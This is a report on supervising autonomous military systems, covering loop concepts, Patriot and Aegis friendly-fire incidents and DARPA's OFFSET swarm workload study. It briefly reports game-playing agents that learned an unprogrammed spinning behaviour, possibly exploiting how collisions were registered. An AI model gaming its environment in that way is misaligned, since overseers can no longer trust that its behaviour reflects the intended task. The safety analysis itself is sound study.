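# Human-autonomy teams with little human intervention in military reconnaissance, navigation and fire support, and their safety

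## What it means to supervise machines that scout, navigate and fire

A human-autonomy team is a group of people and autonomous machines that depend on one another to complete a shared task. Armed forces are building such teams with drones, ground vehicles, boats and software, and use them for reconnaissance (finding out what is in an area), navigation (getting there and back) and fire support (attacks by artillery, missiles, aircraft or drones to support forces elsewhere on the battlefield). The best-known design is the "loyal wingman", in which one pilot directs a handful of fairly cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, counted seven countries with at least one such programme. They also argue that the definition should include software with no physical form, since most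 of the AI that soldiers deal with is of this kind. Their example is Project Maven, a US system that picks out objects in imagery for analysts.

The person's job in these teams is supervisory control, which means setting goals and limits for a machine, watching it, and intervening when needed rather than steering it continuously.

A hypothetical example can illustrate the basic terms. A patrol leader has to take her soldiers through a village. She has a tablet and six small drones with cameras, two of which also carry a munition. She sends the drones ahead to scout. Someone then shoots at the patrol from a building at the far edge of the village, and she requests fire on the building.

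### Three jobs, nine decisions

Reconnaissance involves deciding where to look and identifying what the cameras have picked up. Navigation involves choosing a route and deciding what to avoid, such as other aircraft, walls and wires. In fire support, a person or machine nominates targets, chooses among them, approves the attack, carries it out, and stops it if the situation changes. An engagement is one weapon's attack on one target, from the decision to attack through to the effect.

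*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) divides the work in the usual way, in which people keep the overall mission and the high-level decisions, and machines carry out assigned tasks such as reconnaissance and navigation. The high-level decisions still depend on the results of those tasks. Suppose a drone's software labels a figure at a window "armed man". Every later decision about fire rests on that label, so if the figure is holding a broom, the leader still makes the high-level decision but bases it on false information. The drone's route matters in a similar way, because it determines which side of a wall the drone films.

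### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when she must approve each action, on the loop when she can watch the system and stop it, and out of the loop when she can do neither once the system has started. If she says nothing, no attack takes place when she is in the loop, but the attack goes ahead when she is on the loop.

| Decision | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
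| Where to look | Leader approves each search area | Drones pick areas; she can redirect them | Drones pick areas inside a boundary she set before launch |
| What the cameras have picked up | She confirms each label before anyone uses it | Software labels; she can correct it | Software labels, and the drones act on the labels |
| Route | She approves each route | Drones pick; she can reroute them | Drones pick |
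| What to keep clear of | She approves each change to the no-go zones | Software updates the zones; she can overrule it | Software updates the zones |
| Nominate a target | She accepts or rejects each nomination | Software nominates; she can strike a target off | Software nominates |
| Choose a target | She chooses or confirms | Software chooses; she can change the choice | Software chooses |
| Approve the attack | She says yes to each one | The attack proceeds unless she objects | She gave one approval, at launch |
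| Attack | A drone attacks after her yes | A drone attacks while she watches | A drone attacks |
| Stop | She withholds her yes | She must object in time | Only limits set before launch can end it |

In the right-hand column, the leader still decides whether to launch, where the boundary runs, how long the drones stay up and what kinds of target they may attack. But she makes all these decisions before anybody knows about the figure at the window.

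A team can sit in different columns for different tasks. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US academies of science, engineering and medicine, defines the level of automation as the control or authority that a system has for a given task or function. The level of autonomy, how much of a task the machine decides without asking a person, also applies to each task separately. Our patrol leader could be out of the loop on routes, on the loop for search areas and in the loop for attacks. This arrangement may well be sensible, but its weakness is that the labels she relies on when she approves an attack come from a part of the work she has stopped checking.

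### Automation and autonomy

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, consider a pilot who trusts his life to an autopilot but would recoil from a mission on which a drone replaced his wingman. They explain that the autopilot performs a rigid function the pilot can easily verify, while relying on the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will cover him. In their account, automation does a narrow, well-defined job programmed in advance and has no authority to decide under what conditions it operates, while autonomy can respond to situations outside its design and has some authority to direct its own actions.

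Other sources define autonomy differently. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a higher level of automation, and the National Academies' glossary equates "fully automated" with "autonomous". Lyons and colleagues themselves concede that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction between automation and autonomy depends on how a person perceives the machine.

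For questions of safety, the most useful definition of autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its own actions towards a goal in situations its designers did not script one by one. A drone that flies a fixed grid over the village is automated. If smoke covers part of the grid and the drone works out another angle by itself, it has some autonomy. The leader can check the drone's flight against the planned grid, but she has nothing to check the detour against unless the drone also transmits a reason for it.

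Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants complied twice as often with a path planner's proposal to reroute an uncrewed aircraft when the display showed the reason for it. When they saw the reason, their trust in the planner no longer predicted whether they complied. Whether they were right to comply is a question of calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in that situation justifies.

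### Supervising and teaming

Supervisory control runs mostly from the person to the machine, while teaming also makes each depend on the other. Lyons and colleagues list five requirements for a human-autonomy team: the machine has the capability and authority to act, it communicates, its messages let people understand what it is about to do, both sides share an understanding of the task and of who does what, and each depends on the other's work. If a patrol turns left where the plan had it going straight, a drone that shifts its search to the new street and reports this before the leader asks comes close to meeting these requirements. If the drone instead hovers until the leader draws a new search box, it is only under supervisory control.

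Some definitions are stricter than this. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes increasingly close contact, from co-existence through cooperation to collaboration, and reserves the word "teaming" for maximal interdependence with social bonding. Six expendable drones seem unlikely to reach that level. Chen and colleagues rate human-autonomy teaming high on collaboration, autonomy and human involvement, and rate plain autonomous systems low on human involvement. A leader who glances at a tablet during a firefight is probably closer to the low rating.

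Most research described as teaming studies a different arrangement. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the teams worked. In the largest cluster, 18 studies, one AI system advised one person, who made the final decision, often about how to label a picture. Seven papers dealt with aviation, the military or space. Six put one person with two AI systems, and only a handful used more. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer between types of team, which is good reason for caution in citing this literature to support having one soldier supervise six drones.

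The leader can command the drones and also depend on them as teammates, since the National Academies hold that who controls whom is independent of whether a group is a team. Tsamados et al. (2024) go further, using examples from defence to argue that human control is better understood as the product of several agents working together than as exclusive human supervision. This seems to describe control accurately, because whether an attack stops depends on the radio link, the software's alert and the leader's attention together. It is less useful for deciding who is accountable for the attack if it does not stop.

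### Teammate or tool

Much of the long-running argument over whether to call these machines "teammates" comes from that question of who answers for them. The National Academies committee makes the most careful case for the word. It argues that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members. In its view, the word doesn't imply that the machine is like a human or that people lose control of it. The committee prefers the comparison with human-animal teams and advises against giving machines human-like features. It favors "teammate" because the term lets people draw on more than three decades of research on how teams work.

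Lyons and colleagues argue that people cooperate through social habits, and that they will endlessly monitor and second-guess a machine that is both highly autonomous and closely tied to their own work unless they believe it has good intentions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, teams of humans and machines also need the trust, acceptance, tolerance and social connection that human soldiers rely on.

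The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to describe machines as "supertools", such as powerful appliances and tele-operated devices, rather than as teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis (2026)* summarises his argument that the teammate metaphor blurs responsibility and invites automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM that the word "partner" anthropomorphises AI, and that only its answers matter.

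In an experiment on the effect of such labels, researchers at the consultancy BCG gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same error-ridden document, attributing it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee" (Fortune, 2026). According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), framing the AI as an employee led participants to find 18% fewer errors. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability that participants assigned to the AI rose by 8. The figures are weak evidence about soldiers watching a video feed, because they come from a consultancy's own study of office workers reading a document. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because the patrol leader is there mostly to check the machine's work.

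A machine can also fill a position in a team without working well with its teammates. The National Academies describe a study in which software filled one of three positions in a remotely piloted aircraft crew. It could communicate in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what information the others needed. They had to ask for it, so the crew processed its targets later.

The dispute is still open, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like? (2025)*, a set of essays in a human-factors journal, is devoted to it. The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. The academies' committee rejects human-like design and keeps people in control, which removes much of what Shneiderman objects to. They still disagree about whether the word itself does harm, and where weapons are involved, the argument from responsibility seems stronger. It is reasonable to call the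 whole arrangement a team, because its members depend on one another, while still calling the drones machines.

### Emergent behaviour and malfunction

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in what a group does that nobody programmed into any single member. Suppose each of the six drones is designed to move towards movement and keep a safe distance from the others. If a market is busy on the east side of the village, all six will drift east and leave the west side unwatched, even though each drone is working as designed.

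A malfunction is a departure from the specification, such as a dead camera or a program that miscalculates distance. The leader can send a faulty drone home, but sending home any one of the six that drifted east would change nothing, because the drift comes from how the rules combine. The two problems can also occur together. If one drone's broken sensor reports movement where there is none, five working drones could follow it.

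People can be part of the pattern. In the aircraft-crew study above, the human members gradually conformed to the software's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Odd behaviour by a single machine is different. Lyons and colleagues mention game-playing agents that learned to spin their spacecraft as they flew, possibly because the game registered collisions only at the ship's centre. Nobody programmed the spinning, but it was confined to the individual ship and did not interfere with the human partner.

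### Four kinds of uncontrolled entity

An uncontrolled entity is any person or machine whose actions affect the team but that neither the operator nor the team's software can direct. The village may contain four kinds, and the leader has different information about each.

A supervisor may lose the radio link to one of her own drones when it goes behind a hill. She knows its last orders and its programming, so she can make a fair guess at what it is doing, but she cannot intervene.

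Allied systems, such as another unit's aircraft, are under someone else's command. The supervisor has to contact the people who command them, and their aims may change without her knowing. *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a review of the National Academies report, describes ground soldiers who cannot secure a position until pilots have destroyed a target there. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups' aims change. Mistakes between allies can lead to fratricide, an attack that kills or injures one's own or allied forces.

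Bystanders take no orders from anyone in the fight and have no duty to behave predictably. They may run towards a drone or away from it for reasons that no sensor detects. Of the four, only the enemy has a motive to mislead the team, and may study the drones' behaviour to do so.

The team has to do this sorting by camera, in poor light and often from a few pixels. An entity can also move from one kind to another, as when a drone under the leader's control loses contact. The man with the broom is still a bystander if the software labels him as something else.

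### Authority to stop, and the means to use it

A leader on the loop has the authority to stop an attack. To use it she needs a reason to object, and she needs to find that reason before the attack is past recall. In symbols:

*t*(notice) + *t*(judge) + *t*(send) < *t*(warning)

In a made-up example, the tablet warns her 20 seconds before the point of no return. She needs 6 seconds to notice the alert and 12 to study the picture, and her stop order takes 1 second to arrive, so she can stop the attack with a second to spare. If both armed drones raise an alert at the same moment, she has to study one picture after the other. The second picture adds 12 seconds, so her order on that attack arrives after 31 seconds, 11 too late. She still has full authority over the second attack, but she is out of the loop because she can't stop it in time. This is one reason why fan-out, the number of machines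 one person can supervise before some wait too long for attention, matters for safety as well as for efficiency.

More time would not help if she lacked information. Even with a full minute, she would have no grounds to object if her tablet displayed only the words "armed man". A leader in the loop can refuse any attack, but may likewise have only the software's label to base a refusal on.

Finally, if the radio link fails during an attack she is supervising on the loop, her stop order will not reach the drone. The drone will then either break off or continue the attack, depending on a setting somebody chose before launch.

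## The Patriot missile system and the friendly aircraft it shot down in 2003

In a well-documented case, crews of the US Army's Patriot system had the authority to stop an attack but little information to help them decide whether to do so. Patriot defends an area against missiles and aircraft. Each battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several missile launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates a group of batteries. Software tracks objects in the sky and classifies them, for instance as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third aircraft fired on a Patriot radar.

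Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, when the system fires unless somebody stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system, traces how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. He learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls the software "brittle" there, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

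When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. It reversed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because a person could not direct every step of intercepting a ballistic missile in the time available. Analysts still dispute how well Patriot performed in that war, but Hawley recalls that the Army was complacent afterward and that his arguments for caution in 1992 had no effect.

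By 2003, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was starting its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that the crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend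 or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes.

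Several other things had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were written to cover the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

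The missing IFF reply probably seemed to confirm the symbol, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed because the software already used the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The crew had three times as long as the patrol leader in the earlier example, but almost nothing on their screen gave them a reason to object.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but causing no US casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, which cited CENTCOM. The Defense Science Board adds that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system.

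It is much less clear how the Patriot's software classified the F-16, or what the Patriot's crew saw. According to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), the battery locked on and prepared to fire. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site and a weaker source, reports instead that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF signal as friendly. If that is right, the software correctly identified the F-16 with nobody supervising the battery, and it was the pilot who misidentified the Patriot.

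The pilot could not see any of this. He had only a warning that a radar was tracking him, a day after a Patriot had killed two allied airmen. For him and other allied pilots, a friendly battery was an allied uncontrolled entity. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth on other crews who manoeuvred hard when Patriot radars locked on to them and made frantic calls to the radar control planes to get the lock broken.

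### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives CENTCOM's account of what happened next. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

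They may have had less reason for confidence than they thought. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate a false ballistic missile track. If the two batteries agreed because their radars interfered with each other, their agreement was no stronger evidence of a missile than one battery's report.

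The tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. On Hawley's reading, the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The father of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, told reporters that his son saw the launch and tried to evade, but had less than ten seconds (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*).

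So the director gave the order as though he were in the loop, with the system needing his approval to fire, when he was only on the loop, supervising a system that could fire without it. CENTCOM did not say exactly how long the command post's staff had, only that they had to act quickly.

The published accounts differ on two points. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch. According to the summary quoted by NBC News, the post broke procedure by ordering the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, a recommendation he considers hindsight.

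### Why a mostly reliable machine is hard to supervise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. He describes the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The team blamed "undisciplined automation" by the designers, who had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor what remained. It also blamed "automation misuse" (automation bias) by crews who trusted the output too readily.

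The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), twenty years before the war. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

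People monitor machines poorly because their attention fades. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. People also struggle to take over from a machine because skills fade without practice, and the machine is likely to need help in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than normal. They must also work out what is going on, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to do so. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled industrial plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

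This leads to her best-known irony, that the automated systems that need human intervention least often may need the most investment in operator training. Hawley records that after 1991 the Army instead lowered the experience level of Patriot crews and cut their training. Routine personnel moves also took soldiers out of the job before they could become good at it. He doubts that simulators can fully make up for this, because the extreme situations in which people have to intervene are the hardest to simulate. The law had for years required "positive human control" over such systems, a forerunner of the US directive on autonomous weapons, but in his experience merely having someone at the console was often enough to satisfy it.

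Misplaced trust and the lack of a picture of the airspace fit the evidence on the 2003 shootdowns much better than poor vigilance in the narrow sense, which explains less than Vane's question implies. Nothing in the RAF inquiry suggests that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were bored or looking away. They noticed the symbol, followed the procedure and fired within the minute, and more alert operators might have fired sooner. The command post was, if anything, too absorbed in a false missile track.

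### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days of war. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that the software recognises all nine real missiles and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the friendly sorties as missiles. The share of alarms that are real is then:

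9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

| Friendly sorties mislabelled | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

If a system labels 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, four out of five of its alarms would therefore be false. For most alarms to be real, it has to mislabel fewer than about 1 in 4,600 friendly flights.

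The bottom row matches what the batteries fired at. By Hawley's count, nine of the 11 US engagements hit real missiles and two hit allied aircraft. The rate of false alarms must have been higher than two in 11, because not every false alarm ended in a launch. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter Robert Riggs was embedded with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The Register (2004) reprinted an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot.

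The calculation is crude because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board reckoned that the 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If ten batteries each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of mislabelling a given flight, the flight's overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000. The calculation also omits six Iraqi missiles that, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot crews let pass because of where they were going to land. Adding them would raise the 18% in the second row to 27%.

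The odds were even worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine successful engagements were against ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only target that a US battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war. The RAF inquiry similarly said that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Tighter criteria would have made it easier for a real missile to get through. The coalition was worried about chemical warheads, and none of the ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged did any damage. This is a good argument for fast automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but a much weaker one for trusting all of the software's labels equally.

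### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea, and it too can automate the whole sequence from tracking to firing. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes how Aegis crews write rules in advance for what kinds of track the ship may engage and how much human approval each needs. Crews can switch these rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, on and off as the threat changes. Writing them requires a crew to think before combat about what the system should do. The Army, by contrast, told Patriot crews to trust their system, whose automatic mode Hawley describes as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence its logic.

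Hawley's examples of organisations that handle dangerous technology reliably include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people stay wary of what might go wrong, but he does not think Patriot units qualify.

Fatal mistakes have also happened on the Navy's Aegis ships. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. Ding traces the error partly to the display, which showed altitude but not its rate of change. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also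 have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, without alerting anybody.

The Vincennes crew decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, so they had much longer than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. In December 2024 there was even more time to stop firing. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, under attack from Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, fired on a returning F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to the investigation that Air Force Times quotes. The Gettysburg shot down one jet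 and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to several factors and mentions the stress on crews and equipment only hours after the strike group's first attack on Yemen.

These cases show that when the rules are flexible and people have a larger role, the crew can make the error instead of the software. The Navy's doctrine still seems the better design, because it lets a commander allow automatic fire against one kind of threat without allowing it against all of them. The cases don't show that Aegis is more dangerous than Patriot, since nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each has tracked without incident.

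### Would better training have prevented the deaths?

The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training, and criticised the emphasis on rote drills. Ding argues, however, that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's identification problems left them so little time and information to overrule it. He thinks Raytheon and the Army made the decisive mistakes years earlier, when they developed the software with hardly any input from the soldiers who would use it.

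The RAF inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had held fire on the Tornado, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But to hold fire while an apparent missile flew at them, the crew needed a reason to doubt the symbol on their display, and they lacked that more than they lacked time. More of the same training would not have given them that reason, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It might even have made them faster to fire.

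A different kind of training could have helped. Ding notes, citing Scharre, that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. A crew that knew of the fault would have had some reason to wait. But they would still have had no evidence about this particular track without the missing codes, the missing communications equipment or a working transponder in the Tornado.

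Training is a more plausible remedy in the case of the F/A-18, because the tactical director needed to know only that "ready" meant "fire". But Hawley allows that the director may have known this and forgotten it under pressure, in which case more training might not have helped. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents, so operators no longer have to remember what "ready" means to avoid firing by accident. Weapon Safe might not have saved White, though, because a director with two batteries reporting the same missile could well have consented.

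In follow-up work, Hawley's team tested a course of repeated practice with difficult cases on soldiers from an operational unit and judged the results positive. The Army then let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley reported that crews testing new Patriot software still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when the test departed from the script. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to do it reliably.

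On balance, better training would have made both shootdowns less likely, but the design and the missing equipment explain more of what happened. The claim about time holds for ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask permission to fire. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for every engagement. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles and says it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against them.

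## One operator and a swarm of a hundred scouting robots

Armed forces want one person to supervise the many machines needed to scout a town, whereas each Patriot crew supervised one system with a narrow job. The best-documented attempt is OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2017 and ended with a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the programme aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots. In such a team, called a swarm, the machines coordinate with one another and a person commands them as a group.

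DARPA had two companies, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each build a complete swarm system and test it in the mock towns where soldiers train for urban combat. In a 2019 exercise, the teams had up to 30 minutes per run to find a mock city hall, isolate it and secure an objective inside (DARPA, 2019). By the last exercise, a shift could last three and a half hours.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the final mission from the Raytheon team's side. Printed tags resembling square barcodes represented everything the robots had to find, including bystanders, enemy fighters, bombs and clues. The robots searched the town for clues, used them to locate a "high-value target", and then tried to secure it. Some tags carried Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until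 a "medic" revived it.

According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), the team had hoped to bring 250 robots but ended up with 183, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 drones. All were small commercial models costing $3,900 or less. A drone could fly for 10 to 20 minutes before someone had to change its battery.

### Commanding groups instead of vehicles

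The swarm commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could rotate the model, zoom in on a building, or point at a robot to see its battery level, task and planned route.

The commander gave orders as "tactics", such as surveilling a building. The commander picked the building, and software called the dispatcher chose the nearest free robots with the right equipment. This tactic required four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone then planned its own route and flew home when it had finished, its battery ran low or a tag neutralised it. Before a mission, the team also combined tactics into a plan so that the commander could start a whole phase with a single signal.

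The commander was therefore on the loop for routes and could stop or recall a robot. If a robot got stuck behind another and could not free itself, the commander could "nudge" it, which made a drone climb a little and plan again.

With this design, one person could attempt the job. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, reports that an operator's workload rises steeply with swarm size under manual control but can stay constant when the operator commands the swarm as a group.

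### What the workload study measured

Adams and her colleagues collected data from two commanders over 12 shifts. Both had helped to develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. They had far more practice with their system than the Patriot crews of 2003 had with theirs.

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental effort, listening, speaking and physical effort. Every five seconds the software combined these estimates and a value for visual effort into a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload.

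| Part of the exercise | Overload estimates | Usable estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 377 | 12,181 | 3.1% |
| The eight shifts in the mock town | 300 | 10,211 | 2.9% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 70 | 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after they left | 57 | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift with network failures | 76 | 1,250 | 6.1% |

The paper gives the overall share as 3.19%, apparently because it divides the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones instead of by the total. The difference is trivial. Rain forced four shifts into a hotel conference room, where the commanders had only simulated robots, but this also makes little difference.

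The 3% average is more misleading than these slips. On 16 November the team wanted to get every working robot moving in front of DARPA's invited visitors, and 15 minutes before the start the commander rated their own stress at the top of the scale. Robots blocked one another over the crowded launch area. The commander would normally have waited for them to sort themselves out, but with an audience watching, stepped in early and issued one order after another. The commander was overloaded for an estimated one-sixth or so of those 35 minutes, and the longest unbroken stretch lasted over two minutes. If a patrol needs its commander's attention, it will probably be during a stretch like this one, so the average is a poor measure of the risk.

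The score itself is also unreliable and could be too low or too high. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual effort, taken from a model of a different task. The score therefore did not rise when there was suddenly a lot to look at. One of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload, at 35%. The noise meter cut out during every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values around the mean of the good readings. Stress also raises heart rate, which made the software overestimate physical effort and may have pushed some scores over the threshold. The neural networks came from *SAHRTA* (2020), a laboratory study in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

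The score measured how hard the commanders were working, so even a perfect score would not have shown how many mistakes they missed. For example, a commander can have a comfortable workload after he or she has stopped checking a group of robots.

### How many robots, and how many people?

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely" to the question in the paper's title. IEEE Spectrum also reported that one person could manage more than 100 robots and was overloaded only 3% of the time.

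In the main shifts with one commander, the team had 81 to 93 physical robots available and made up the rest of the hundred with simulated ones. On 16 November the commander deployed 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 after the visitors had left and the team had added 30 simulated robots. Simulated robots were easier to supervise because they never blocked one another and always carried out their orders. In the study's largest shift, the team put 140 physical robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

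The contractors claimed larger swarms. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system, and that one user controlled 174 platforms with Northrop's. No single-commander shift in Adams and colleagues' table matches the Raytheon figure, but the table omits some of the team's shifts.

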